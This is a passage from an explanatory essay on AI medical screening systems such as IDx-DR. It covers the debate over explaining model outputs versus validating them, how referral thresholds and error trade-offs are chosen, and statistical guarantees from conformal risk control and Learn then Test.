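# Explaining AI decisions or setting their rules: explanations and referral thresholds in medical screening

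## What it means to explain a decision and what it means to set its rule

Screening tests people who have no symptoms of a disease, to find the few who have it while treatment can still do the most good. A screening test sorts people into those who need a referral (to a further test, a second reading or a specialist) and those who can wait for the next round. It rarely settles a diagnosis. Until recently, trained people did nearly all of this sorting, such as radiologists reading breast X-rays or eye specialists reading photographs of the retina. Software now does some of it. Since 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) has accepted software in place of human readers for chest X-rays in tuberculosis screening of people aged 15 and over, and WHO (2025) maintained that recommendation, though only as a conditional one. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a system that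 screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading the images.

An AI screening system has two parts. A model, usually a neural network trained on many labelled images, turns the patient's data into a score that should rise with the chance of disease. A rule then turns the score into an action. The people responsible for the system can try to understand why the model scores patients as it does, or they can set the rule, test it and make sure the system follows it.

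### One case, from image to action

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018 to screen for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. According to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026), the system is now called LumineticsCore. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how the system works, from camera to result.

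A person with diabetes and no known eye disease visits a family doctor. A staff member with four hours of training takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks only whether the field of view, focus, colour and exposure make the pictures usable. If they fail, the operator gets three attempts, then widens the pupils with drops and gets three more. Once there are four good images, a set of detectors searches them for known signs of the disease, such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits called exudates. A separately trained algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into one result for the patient, and a threshold fixed before the trial began determines which of two messages appears. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), one message is "More than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional", and the other is a negative result with an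 instruction to rescreen in 12 months.

An explanation would come between the fused result and the message, as an account of which lesions, in which eye, put this patient over the threshold. Neither message contains one. Rules determine who may have the test, which images are good enough, where the threshold is, and what action goes with each message.

### Four things a user may know

Someone who works with such a system might know how the model computes, why it gave this output for this person, how often it is right, and what action follows from each score. As IDx-DR shows, a person can know some of these things without knowing the others.

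Only an outline of how the model works is public. Abràmoff and colleagues describe the lesion detectors and the million or so image patches used to train them, but the company holds the copyright in the source code and does not release it. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls deep neural networks opaque because they are too complex for a human to comprehend why a given input leads to a given output. Publishing the code does not remove this opacity. For example, anyone can inspect the code of Mirai, an open-source model that estimates breast cancer risk from mammograms (breast X-rays), but it is a deep network and so is still opaque in Holm's sense.

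A case-level explanation is an answer to why the system gave a particular output for one patient. Some products provide part of one. The mammography software in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious regions on the image. By default it marked only regions scoring above 60 out of 100, so the marks also depended on a threshold. Such marks show where the model found something but not what it found. A family doctor who receives an IDx-DR message has less information than this.

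The trial did, by contrast, record how often the system is right. An independent reading centre found more than mild retinopathy in 198 people, and IDx-DR flagged 173 of them. Another 621 did not have it, and the system passed 556 of them. These counts are exact for the trial participants, but applying them to other people gives estimates with a margin of a few percentage points. The action that follows each result is fully known because it is printed in the message.

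So the doctor can know the system's error rates and what to do next without knowing how the model works or why it referred this patient. A doctor could also understand every line of a simple points checklist but not know how often it is right, because nobody ever tested it.

### The measures, in a thousand people

Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, with a system about as accurate as IDx-DR was in its trial. The figures are invented for illustration.

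| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 87 | 90 | 177 |
| Not referred | 13 | 810 | 823 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system refers, here 87 of 100 (87%). Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not refer, here 810 of 900 (90%). Positive predictive value is the share of referred people who have the disease, here 87 of 177 (49%), so about half of the referrals are right even though the system is quite accurate.

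That last figure depends heavily on how common the disease is. If only 20 of the 1,000 had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield about 17 correct referrals and 98 false ones, and the positive predictive value would drop to 15%. In the IDx-DR trial, the positive predictive value was 73% (173 of 238), according to the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces. But about 24% of participants had the disease, and the investigators had deliberately recruited some people with poorly controlled diabetes to have enough cases. WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* makes the same point about tuberculosis, which typically affects fewer than 5% of people in a screening population but 10 to 20% of those who come to a clinic and need triage.

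Calibration is how closely a model's predicted risks match observed frequencies, before any threshold is applied. If a model gives 1,000 people a risk of 10% each and about 100 turn out to be ill, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 turn out to be ill, its predicted risks are about three times too high. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in heart surgery, stresses that a poorly calibrated model may still rank patients perfectly, and that developers often fail to check calibration. Calibration matters when a doctor tells a patient "your risk is 10%", but a plain cut-off needs only the ranking, since doubling every score and the threshold would refer the same people. Mirai's raw outputs are not probabilities, and the clinic in *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (2026) set its threshold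 at the top tenth of past scores, taking into account how many women its staff could handle.

Validation means measuring a system's performance on cases that were not used to build it. In the IDx-DR trial, an outside contractor locked the software and kept the company away from it until the data were final. WHO likewise required that developers have no access to the X-rays used in its evaluations. Test conditions matter as much as keeping developers away. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images, ten percentage points higher than the trial result in clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the gap to the trial's stricter reference standard, novice photographers and less selected group of patients.

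### Three kinds of rule

The simplest rule is a cut-off on a score. Stop TB Partnership's *Introduction to Threshold Selection*, a training module for tuberculosis programmes, gives an example in which software has scored chest X-rays from 15 people, three of whom have the disease, on a scale from 0 to 100. The model and the images stay the same, and only the threshold changes. At a threshold of 75, the programme sends one person for a confirmatory test and misses two cases. At 50, it sends three people and misses one case. At 35, it sends seven and misses none.

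The number itself carries no meaning outside the product and the place. Stop TB Partnership warns that an X-ray scored 30 by one program is not as likely to show tuberculosis as an X-ray scored 30 by another. When Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, tested one such program in South African communities, they had to go down to a threshold of 5 to reach 90% sensitivity, where the developer had calibrated it to 50. (There is a formula for choosing a cut-off from the costs of the two kinds of error; it belongs with the choice of thresholds.)

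A fixed list of conditions or exclusions needs no score. WHO's recommendation covers frontal chest X-rays, not side views, of people aged 15 and over. IDx-DR is for adults who have been diagnosed with diabetes but not retinopathy, and for use with only one model of camera. Its trial excluded anyone who reported persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters. Such lists are crude, but a receptionist can apply them and an auditor can later check whether they were followed.

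Another rule, the hand-over, sends a case to a person when the system cannot judge it. IDx-DR has one for poor-quality images. Of 852 trial participants with a usable reference grading, 33 got "insufficient quality" as their final output, and 10 of those 33 had more than mild retinopathy. Treating an unreadable image as a negative result would have missed all ten. The FDA summary accordingly includes a warning that a patient with no result needs an immediate retest or a referral.

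### The layout with two cut-offs

Poor images are one reason for a hand-over. A score in the middle of the range is another, and a rule can provide for it with a lower and an upper cut-off in place of a single threshold:

- below the lower cut-off, the system clears the person until the next round;
- between the two, a clinician reads the case and decides;
- at or above the upper cut-off, the system refers.

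If the two cut-offs move together until they meet, the middle band disappears and the system is back to one threshold, deciding everything alone.

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated this layout on past German mammograms. At two screening sites that had supplied no training data, the model alone, with one threshold, did worse than the average single radiologist, with 84.6% sensitivity against 87.2% and 91.3% specificity against 93.4%. With two cut-offs and a radiologist reading the middle band, the combination reached 89.8% sensitivity and 94.3% specificity, and the software correctly cleared 63% of examinations by itself. Both set-ups used the same network, so the gain came from the rule for which cases it decided alone. The result should be discounted somewhat because Vara, which makes the software,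 funded the study and employed several of its authors. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident output. The data included only cancers found by screening, so a cancer that both original readers missed could not be counted as an error for the radiologists or the software.

Vara's product later went into regular use at 12 German sites, where Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Two separately tuned models served the two cut-offs. The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal and put 1.5% above the upper cut-off, leaving roughly 42% in between. But the scores triggered much milder actions than in the simulation, and radiologists still read every examination. "Normal" was a label in their worklist, and a score above the upper cut-off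 produced an alert only if the radiologist had already judged the images unsuspicious. The effect of a pair of cut-offs on patients therefore depends on what happens on each side of them, because the same layout can take the human reader out of most cases or out of none. Where to put the lower cut-off is also unsettled. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, start from the premise that nobody has yet made clear how to set it.

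### What the two sides claim

Holm calls one side of this disagreement the Validation View. It holds that a clinician is justified in using an opaque system's output if the system has passed the safety and reliability tests that medicine applies to drugs and devices. Its supporters point out that doctors prescribe some drugs because good trials support them, even though nobody has worked out their mechanism. A screening programme can use test results to estimate how often errors will occur, and a fixed rule to determine what happens to each patient. Outsiders can check both the results and the rule.

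On the Explanation View, the clinician must also have an explanation of why the system gave this output for this patient. A sensitivity of 87% means that the system misses 13 in 100 patients who have the condition, but it doesn't help the clinician identify them. Supporters of explanation say that a clinician who cannot see the reasons for an output cannot catch such an error or properly answer for the decision when the patient asks why it was made.

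All sides in this dispute support testing. They disagree about outputs that come without reasons from a well-tested system, such as IDx-DR. Part of the disagreement is about whether people who see reasons catch more errors, and whether performance measured in one set of clinics holds up in the next. Those questions are empirical, but they don't cover the whole disagreement, because a doctor might owe a patient a reason even if reasons never improved a referral.

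## How a referral threshold is chosen

Anyone who governs a screening system by setting its rule has to choose the score that triggers a referral. Accuracy figures alone aren't enough to make that choice, because someone also has to judge how many needless referrals are acceptable for each extra case found.

Doctors routinely make such judgements without numbers. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts two cases. Malaria kills so quickly that clinicians may treat it even when it is not very probable, but they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung because the drugs are so toxic. In 1975, two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, turned this weighing into a formula for deciding whether to treat. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* argues that the same reasoning covers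 other decisions, including referral to a higher level of care.

### The break-even risk

Suppose a person's risk of disease is p. If she has the disease, a referral helps her because treatment starts earlier. If she doesn't, the referral brings only worry, lost time and perhaps a biopsy. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines the benefit B as how much better off a sick person is with the action than without it, and the harm H as how much worse off a healthy person is with it. Both must be in the same unit, such as deaths or years of healthy life.

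Referring people at risk p produces an average benefit of p × B and an average harm of (1 − p) × H. The referral is worth making when the benefit is at least as large as the harm:

p × B ≥ (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p ≥ H / (H + B)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H. If catching a case is worth 19 needless referrals, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If it is worth 99, the threshold is 1%. The ratio can also be calculated from the threshold. Someone who refers at 5% acts as if catching one case were worth 19 needless referrals, whether or not they have made that comparison.

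The formula uses a risk, so if a model's scores are not probabilities, someone has to find which score corresponds to the break-even risk. The formula also assumes that B is the same at every value of p, which may not be true in screening. If tumours with low scores are mostly small and slow-growing, catching them does less good than catching the others, and a cut-off based on the average benefit will be too low.

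A screening referral usually leads to another test, not straight to treatment. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes one threshold for testing and a higher one for treating without a test, with testing justified only between the two. A screening cut-off is a testing threshold, so B has to allow for cases that the follow-up test misses, and H has to include the risks of that test. The 2019 guidelines of the American Society for Colposcopy and Cervical Pathology also use two thresholds. They recommend colposcopy (a close inspection of the cervix, often with a biopsy) once the immediate risk of severe precancer or cancer reaches 4%. From 60%, treatment without a prior biopsy is the preferred option for most adults.

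### Two cut-offs in 10,000 people

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, 60 of whom have the disease, and can set its software to either of two cut-offs. The figures are invented.

| | Cut-off A | Cut-off B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 96% |
| Cases found | 54 | 48 |
| Cases missed | 6 | 12 |
| Needless referrals | 994 | 398 |
| All referrals | 1,048 | 446 |

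Moving from cut-off B to cut-off A finds 6 more cases and makes about 596 more needless referrals, or 99 for each extra case. The move is therefore worthwhile only if missing a case is at least 99 times as bad as a false referral. The formula gives the same result. Of the 602 people referred under A but not under B, 6 have the disease, which is a risk of 1%, the break-even risk for a ratio of 99.

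The choice between cut-offs A and B affects only the 602 people whose scores fall between them. Their average risk is 1%, which is too low to justify referral in a programme with a break-even risk of 3%. About 5% of all people referred under A have the disease, but that average includes people with very high scores, whom either cut-off would refer.

The same confusion between average risk and risk at the cut-off occurs with real tests. CA125 is a blood protein that often rises in ovarian cancer, and British doctors have long used 35 units per millilitre as the cut-off. Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* that 9% of women at or above the cut-off have ovarian cancer, while a woman whose result is exactly 35 has a risk of only about 1%. The 9% average implies about 10 needless referrals for each cancer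 found, but among women right at the cut-off there are about 99.

Standard statistical criteria for choosing a cut-off also weigh missed cases against needless referrals, but implicitly. Simple accuracy, the share of people classified correctly, is higher for B, which makes 410 errors, than for A, which makes 1,000. It is higher still if nobody is referred, because that produces only 60 errors. Youden's index, a common criterion that adds sensitivity and specificity, is higher for A. Here one percentage point of sensitivity is 0.6 of a sick person and one percentage point of specificity is about 99 healthy people, so the index gives one missed case the same weight as 166 needless referrals. If 120 of the 10,000 people had the disease, and nobody's view of how bad a missed case is had changed, that weight would still fall to 82 needless referrals.

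The criterion can make a large difference to a finished product. Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues, in *Implementation of a Net Benefit Parameter in ROC Curve Decision Thresholds*, took three AI models for mammography and replaced the cut-offs from Youden's index with cut-offs designed to catch as many women with disease as possible. The highest sensitivity among the models rose from 72% to 99%, and the lowest specificity fell from 75% to 48%. (Their abstract also claims a threefold drop in false positives, which is hard to square with a fall in specificity.)

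### The trade-offs in current rules

Few health bodies publish a ratio of B to H, but many publish a threshold, from which the formula gives the ratio. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes the guideline that family doctors in England and Wales use to refer patients with possible cancer. The rule has the same form as a screening rule, although these patients already have symptoms. NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015), last updated in April 2026, generally recommends an urgent referral when symptoms carry a cancer risk of 3% or more. NICE's *Update information* shows the same figure in a May 2025 amendment on cancers of the oesophagus and stomach.

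Before 2015 the threshold was about 5%. Nicholson and colleagues attribute the change to a clinical consensus that weighed earlier diagnosis against overloaded services and needless anxiety. *NICE has missed a key opportunity to improve early cancer diagnosis*, a commentary in Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, complained that the panel had offered no cogent argument for 3%. The complaint seems fair, because a consensus that 5% was too strict does not explain why the threshold should be 3% rather than 2%. A 5% threshold implies that finding one case is worth 19 needless referrals, while 3% implies 32 and 2% implies 49.

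The ratio also doesn't measure how many people a change in the threshold would affect. Moore, Price and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of changing risk thresholds on the number of people*, searched the records of 150,921 English patients aged 40 and over. Lowering the threshold from 3% to 2% would have made 8% more patients eligible for urgent investigation. Lowering it to 1% would have made 136% more eligible, because many common complaints carry a risk between 1% and 2%. For cancers of the oesophagus and stomach, the number would have risen from 211 to 5,044. Moore and colleagues did not measure the benefit, and they warn against assuming that 8% more investigations would bring 8% more early diagnoses.

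English bowel screening shows a trade-off more directly, because its cut-off is changing. People over 50 post a stool sample to a laboratory, which measures traces of blood. NHS England will lower the amount that leads to further tests from 120 to 80 micrograms per gram, with a national roll-out by March 2028, according to its *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (January 2026). Scotland and Wales already use 80. NHS England expects the change to lead to 35% more colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) and to find about 600 more cancers each year, an 11% increase, and 2,000 more people with high-risk polyps.

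Geo News' *England's NHS upgrading bowel cancer screening accuracy* (2026) reports that about 7 million people received a kit in 2023–24 and 68% returned it, which makes about 4.8 million tests. About 2 in 100 tests now lead to a referral. A 35% increase would mean roughly 33,000 more referrals a year, while NHS England's other figure, a rise to 3 in 100, would mean roughly 48,000 more. That is 55 to 78 needless referrals for each extra cancer. If high-risk polyps also count as cases, since removing them can prevent cancer, the figure drops to between 12 and 17, so the definition of a case matters here as much as the cut-off.

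For breast screening, the ratio has to be inferred from what radiologists do. A radiologist who recalls more women finds more cancers, but each additional cancer found brings more false alarms than the one before. If experienced radiologists stop at the best point, the number of extra false alarms they accept there to find one more cancer shows how they weigh the two errors. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) used this reasoning. It took a ratio of 162 for the United States from earlier work and estimated 111 for Europe, where two radiologists usually read each examination.

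| Rule or practice | What counts as a case | Risk at the cut-off | Needless referrals per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, before 2015 | cancer | about 5% | 19 |
| US cervical guidelines, colposcopy | severe precancer or cancer | 4% | 24 |
| NICE, since 2015 | cancer | 3% | 32 |
| English bowel screening, from 120 to 80 | cancer | 1.3–1.8% | 55–78 |
| European breast screening | cancer | 0.9% | 111 |
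| US breast screening | cancer | 0.6% | 162 |

Some of this spread reflects differences in H, since a healthy woman recalled for more breast images suffers less than a healthy person who has a colonoscopy. For this reason, Nicholson and colleagues argue that cheap and nearly harmless tests deserve a lower threshold than endoscopy, and they object to using 3% for everything. NICE's guideline already partly does this by supporting stool tests, chest X-rays and CA125 tests in family practice at risks below 3%.

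The breast screening ratios are the least reliable in the table. They assume that radiologists recall the right number of women, but a radiologist who recalls women for fear of a lawsuit would also produce a high ratio. Fan and colleagues also note that the estimate changes with the statistical model and ignores differences between groups of women.

Even so, the ratios are useful for checking a proposed AI rule against current practice. Fan and colleagues reanalysed a Norwegian simulation in which software cleared the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores before any radiologist saw them. Per 10,000 examinations, recalls fell from 320 to 120 and cancers found fell from 61 to 53. The rule thus avoided 24 needless recalls for each cancer it missed, far fewer than the 111 that European practice implies. By the standard radiologists appear to use, that is too few to justify the missed cancers.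 Fan and colleagues think the reading time saved might still justify the rule, since their measure counted only errors and left out the smaller workload.

### When follow-up is scarce

Many programmes can't refer everyone above the break-even risk. Tuberculosis programmes often start from the number of confirmatory sputum tests they can pay for, then choose an X-ray score for referral that keeps within that number. The Stop TB Partnership gives trainees two exercises in choosing a score, one in which a community project has to cut its testing by 60% and one in which an immigration programme has to reach at least 95% sensitivity, however many tests that takes.

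Preliminary results for CAD4TB, an X-ray program, illustrate the first calculation. Suppose a programme's budget covers tests for 45% of the people it X-rays. With version 6 of the software, the programme would need a cut-off of 70 to stay within that budget, and it would find 80% of the cases. With version 7, a cut-off of 60 would require the same number of tests and find 88%.

The Stop TB Partnership describes several ways to choose the threshold score. The cheapest, "set and forget", is to adopt a figure from the supplier or a published study. This assumes that the software performs the same everywhere, which is unlikely. Staff can also adjust the score in small steps when they see too many missed cases or too many negative tests, or analyse results in rounds until they reach a target. A full local study costs far more. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points,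 a programme needs 138 confirmed cases, which means screening 27,600 people where 5 in 1,000 have tuberculosis.

Matching the number of referrals to the number of available places isn't always the best policy. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, consider a service in which people respond unpredictably to advice. In their example, a model scores 100 people, and a flag from the model raises a person's chance of asking for an appointment from 10% to 60%. The clinic has 20 places and gives them out at random among those who ask. The scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and, for simplicity, equal each person's true risk. The last column follows from their figures.

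| Share flagged | People who ask | Sick people seen |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 15 | 9.8 |
| Top 20% | 20 | 14.0 |
| Top 30% | 25 | 14.2 |
| Top 40% | 30 | 14.0 |

Flagging the top 10% leaves five places empty, and flagging 20% fills them exactly. Flagging 30% does slightly better than 20%, even though five people who ask don't get a place. Some low-risk people ask without being flagged and get places by chance, but fewer of them do when more flagged people are in the queue. At 40%, the advantage disappears because the newly flagged people are at lower risk.

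Chan and colleagues prove that the best cut-off always flags enough people to fill the clinic's places, and sometimes more. A cut-off chosen only for its sensitivity, its specificity or how serious each kind of error is does not change with the size of the clinic, so it is best only by coincidence. In the example, empty places lower the programme's total by more than four patients, while the crowding effect changes it by a fifth of a patient, so a manager who merely kept the clinic full would lose very little.

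The effects were larger in a simulation that Chan and colleagues based on a sepsis warning system at eight New York hospitals. Commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the benefit that the best threshold achieved. With each model at its best threshold, one also outperformed another by up to 22.8% despite ranking patients less well overall. Ranking is usually measured as the chance that a sick patient scores higher than a healthy one, which was 0.806 for the better-performing model and 0.826 for the other. That measure covers every possible threshold, including many that no hospital would use. These results show what is possible rather than what a typical screening programme should expect, because they are maximum differences from a simulation and sepsis alerts are not screening.

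Pauker and Kassirer's formula can account for a shortage of appointments if H includes the harm to the person whose place the referred patient takes. H then rises as the queue grows, and so does the break-even risk. A programme short of colonoscopists may therefore be right to use a higher cut-off than another programme, even if detecting cancer is given the same weight in both.

### Whose values

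The risk p can be estimated from data, but B and H also require a judgement about how bad it is to miss a cancer compared with frightening a healthy person. Skill in building models gives a developer no special authority on that judgement, yet the developer often makes it by default. Stop TB Partnership tells programmes that only the manufacturer can change the threshold in the X-ray software, so a clinic that disagrees with the default has to ask the company. By contrast, *It depends* (Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), which draws on design sessions with 13 radiologists in Denmark and Kenya, lists the decision threshold among the four features of an AI system that have to fit the local setting.

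The ethicist Rosalind McDougall, in *Computer knows best?* (2019), raised the objection on behalf of patients. Her example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments. Any ranking presupposes a goal, such as the longest survival, and a patient may care more about something else. She wanted designers to build systems that could take in each patient's priorities. *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, by Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022), applies a similar argument to thresholds. Patients differ in how they feel about false alarms and missed disease, so a built-in threshold imposes one attitude on all of them. Birch, Creel and colleagues want clinicians to find out each patient's attitude.

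Djulbegovic and colleagues weight the harm by how bad the patient considers it, which could change the threshold substantially. Suppose treatment halves a sick person's 20% risk of dying, and the referral and what follows seriously injure 4 people in 1,000, sick or healthy. For a patient who considers the injury as bad as death, the break-even risk is 0.4% divided by 10%, or 4%. For one who considers it a quarter as bad, the break-even risk is 1%. Both views are reasonable, but a fixed threshold of 2% would be too low for the first patient and too high for the second.

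The case for one rule is partly practical and partly moral. NHS England can plan for 3 referrals in 100 only because every laboratory uses the same cut-off. A programme that moved the cut-off for each person could not predict how many cases it would miss. When appointments are scarce, referring a very anxious patient at a low threshold takes an appointment from someone else, so the choice is not only hers to make. A common rule also protects people who are bad at arguing their case to a doctor.

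A referral rule can set different thresholds for different patients. Nicholson and colleagues report that a 45-year-old woman with a CA125 level of 38 has a 0.6% risk of ovarian cancer, while a 70-year-old with the same level has a 3.1% risk. In January 2026 NICE proposed replacing the single cut-off with cut-offs that depend on age. These would fit women's risks better, but would still apply the same cut-off to two women of the same age who feel differently about a needless scan.

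The most workable arrangement is probably for a public body to set a common threshold and state the ratio behind it, while patients remain free to refuse any referral or tests that follow. NICE does not make its cancer guideline mandatory, and it tells professionals to consider a patient's preferences and values alongside the guideline. For the prostate cancer blood test, the committee deliberately advised doctors only to consider a referral. NICE's *Rationale and impact* explains that many prostate cancers grow slowly and that some men might choose to avoid invasive tests that may not benefit them.

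But the freedom to refuse helps only people above the threshold. Someone just below it who would have accepted a colonoscopy receives a normal result and never learns that she had a choice. If the model's risk estimates are well calibrated, a programme could print each person's risk on the letter, but it would then need a policy for people below the threshold who ask for a referral.

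## What a tested threshold guarantees

Once a programme has fixed a threshold, it can promise to refer everyone who scores at or above it. It may also want to promise that few people with the disease will score below the threshold. A supplier might call both promises guarantees, but the reasons for trusting them are very different.

As long as the software works, every patient whose score crosses the threshold will be referred. This holds in any country and for any mix of patients, because comparing a score with a fixed number always gives the same result. The guarantee requires no test data, and an auditor can check it against the log of scores and referrals. But it doesn't ensure that the scores have anything to do with illness, since a system that assigned scores at random could also meet it.

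A tested threshold gives a statistical guarantee about missed disease. Testers count how many people with a confirmed diagnosis score below the threshold and use that to estimate the share of cases it misses. The estimate's margin of error depends on how many people with the disease were in the test.

### What a test without misses rules out

Call the miss rate m. It is the share of people with the disease whom the system fails to refer, or 1 minus the sensitivity. The chance that a system gets through n sick test cases without a single miss is

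(1 − m)ⁿ

If the miss rate m were 1%, the chance of no misses in 299 sick people would be 0.99 to the power of 299, which is just under 5%. A higher miss rate would make that result even less likely. A tester who sees no misses among 299 sick people can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. With one miss, the same claim requires 473 sick people, and with two misses it requires 628.

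If a system misses none of 30 sick cases, the test rules out only miss rates above about 9.5%. So a system with a perfect record on 30 sick patients from a minority group might still miss nearly one in ten sick patients in that group. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of sick cases gives the approximate upper limit on the miss rate.

These numbers are hard to reach in screening, where few people are sick. In the Norwegian mammography data that Fan and colleagues reanalysed, radiologists found about 6 cancers per 1,000 examinations. At that rate, a test that includes 299 cancers requires about 49,000 examinations. IDx-DR missed 25 of the 198 sick people in its trial, or 12.6%, so by the same reasoning its true miss rate could be as high as about 17%.

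### Finding a cut-off by conformal risk control

A programme more often starts with a limit on misses than with a given cut-off to test, and it wants the highest cut-off that stays within that limit. Setting the limit is a value judgement, as the choice of threshold always is. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a general method for finding the cut-off. The method extends conformal prediction, a family of techniques that Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. These techniques use only a model's outputs, so they work on opaque models as well as readable ones.

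For a screening cut-off, the method goes like this:

1. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, say 5%.
2. Collect the scores of n people who have the disease and whose data played no part in building the model. Researchers call them calibration cases, although they serve to set a cut-off and not to check predicted risks.
3. For each possible cut-off, count the calibration cases that score below it. These are the misses.
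4. Take the highest cut-off for which (misses + 1) / (n + 1) is at most the chosen limit.

With 199 calibration cases and a 5% limit, misses + 1 can be at most 10, because 10/200 is 5%. The programme can accept 9 misses, so the cut-off goes at the tenth-lowest score.

This works because the next sick patient, if she comes from the same population as the other 199, is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when they are all ranked by score. She scores below the cut-off only if she is in one of the ten lowest places, and the chance of that is 10/200, or 5%. This holds even if the model is poor. If it gives many sick people low scores, the cut-off drops until the programme refers almost everyone, so the method limits misses but not needless referrals.

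The "+ 1" counts the next patient as a miss, as a precaution. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, a 2024 paper, points out that this correction is negligible in samples of moderate size, so the result often differs little from ordinary practice. With 199 cases, keeping the observed miss rate under 5% would permit 9 misses, the same number as conformal risk control. The correction matters in small samples. With 30 cases, ordinary practice would permit one miss and conformal risk control permits none. With fewer than 19, even a sample with no misses can't satisfy a 5% limit, and the only safe choice is to refer everyone.

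The method also requires an error that never falls as the cut-off rises. Misses meet this condition, but positive predictive value may go up and down as the cut-off moves. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when an error can both rise and fall, its true rate can exceed the limit by almost any amount.

### An average guarantee and a high-probability one

The 5% in this example is an average over the patients who might come next and over the sets of 199 calibration cases the programme might have collected. But a programme usually collects one set and uses the resulting cut-off for years. If its 199 cases happened to be easy to detect, the tenth-lowest score is too high and the programme will keep missing more than 5% of sick people. This happens in 46% of calibrations of this size, and in about one in twenty the true miss rate is above 7.8%.

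*Learn then Test*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) developed shortly before, offers a stronger guarantee. The user chooses a limit on the miss rate and also a limit on the chance of ending up with a cut-off that breaks it, say 5% for each. The procedure has three steps:

1. Before looking at the calibration cases, list the candidate cut-offs from the lowest (and safest) to the highest.
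2. Starting with the lowest, work out how likely so few misses would be if the true miss rate were 5%. If the probability is 5% or less, accept the cut-off and go on to the next.
3. Stop at the first cut-off that fails, and use the last one accepted.

Someone who tested dozens of cut-offs separately would probably accept a bad one by luck. Stopping at the first failure makes this unlikely. A bad cut-off can then be accepted only if the lowest bad one on the list passes its own test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

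The two methods give quite different results for the same 199 cases, assuming a finely spaced list of cut-offs:

| | Conformal risk control | Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|
| Misses permitted among 199 | 9 | 4 |
| True miss rate, on average | 5% | 2.5% |
| Chance that the true miss rate is above 5% | 46% | 2.7% |

The stronger guarantee requires a lower cut-off, which leads to more needless referrals. It also needs more data. A programme needs at least 99 sick cases without a miss to promise a miss rate of 1% on average, and the 299 from the earlier calculation to promise that rate with 95% confidence.

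Both effects appear in *When accuracy hides risk* (2026), which tested software that analyzes surgical videos and confirms when the surgeon can see clearly enough to proceed safely. When the guarantees held only on average for each group of videos, 19 to 32% of repeated calibrations produced a system that exceeded at least one of its limits. A high-probability rule gave more assurance about the particular system in use, but with one of the two scoring models it confirmed only 6 of 62 adequate views in time, compared with 11 under the average guarantee.

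The high-probability version seems better suited to a national screening programme. An unlucky calibration would affect everyone screened until somebody noticed, and luckier calibrations in other programmes would not help them.

### A test on head scans

*Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment* (Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, 2024) applies Learn then Test to head CT scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. A model estimates the probability of a serious abnormality, such as a bleed or a tumour. Two cut-offs determine whether the system labels a scan as high risk, labels it as low risk, or abstains. The guarantees cover the share of people labelled high risk who have the condition (the positive predictive value) and the share of people labelled low risk who do not (the negative predictive value).

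The researchers used 3,000 scans to set the cut-offs and tested them on the rest of a collection of 9,122. The targets were a positive predictive value of 90% and a negative predictive value of 95%. The system met both and abstained on 14% of scans. A single threshold with the same negative predictive value would have had a positive predictive value of only 55%. False positives fell from 233 to 8.

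The guarantee failed in a second test, on 827 scans that a neuroradiologist with over 30 years of experience had examined closely. The positive predictive value still met its target, but the negative predictive value did not. Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues attribute this to the diagnoses in the larger collection, which a text-matching program had extracted from routine radiology reports. Those reports sometimes overlook an abnormality, so some scans counted as healthy during calibration were not, and the low-risk cut-off looked safer than it was. Both sets of scans came from the same hospital, so calibrating on local scans is not enough if the reference diagnoses are inaccurate.

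### The assumptions behind the guarantee

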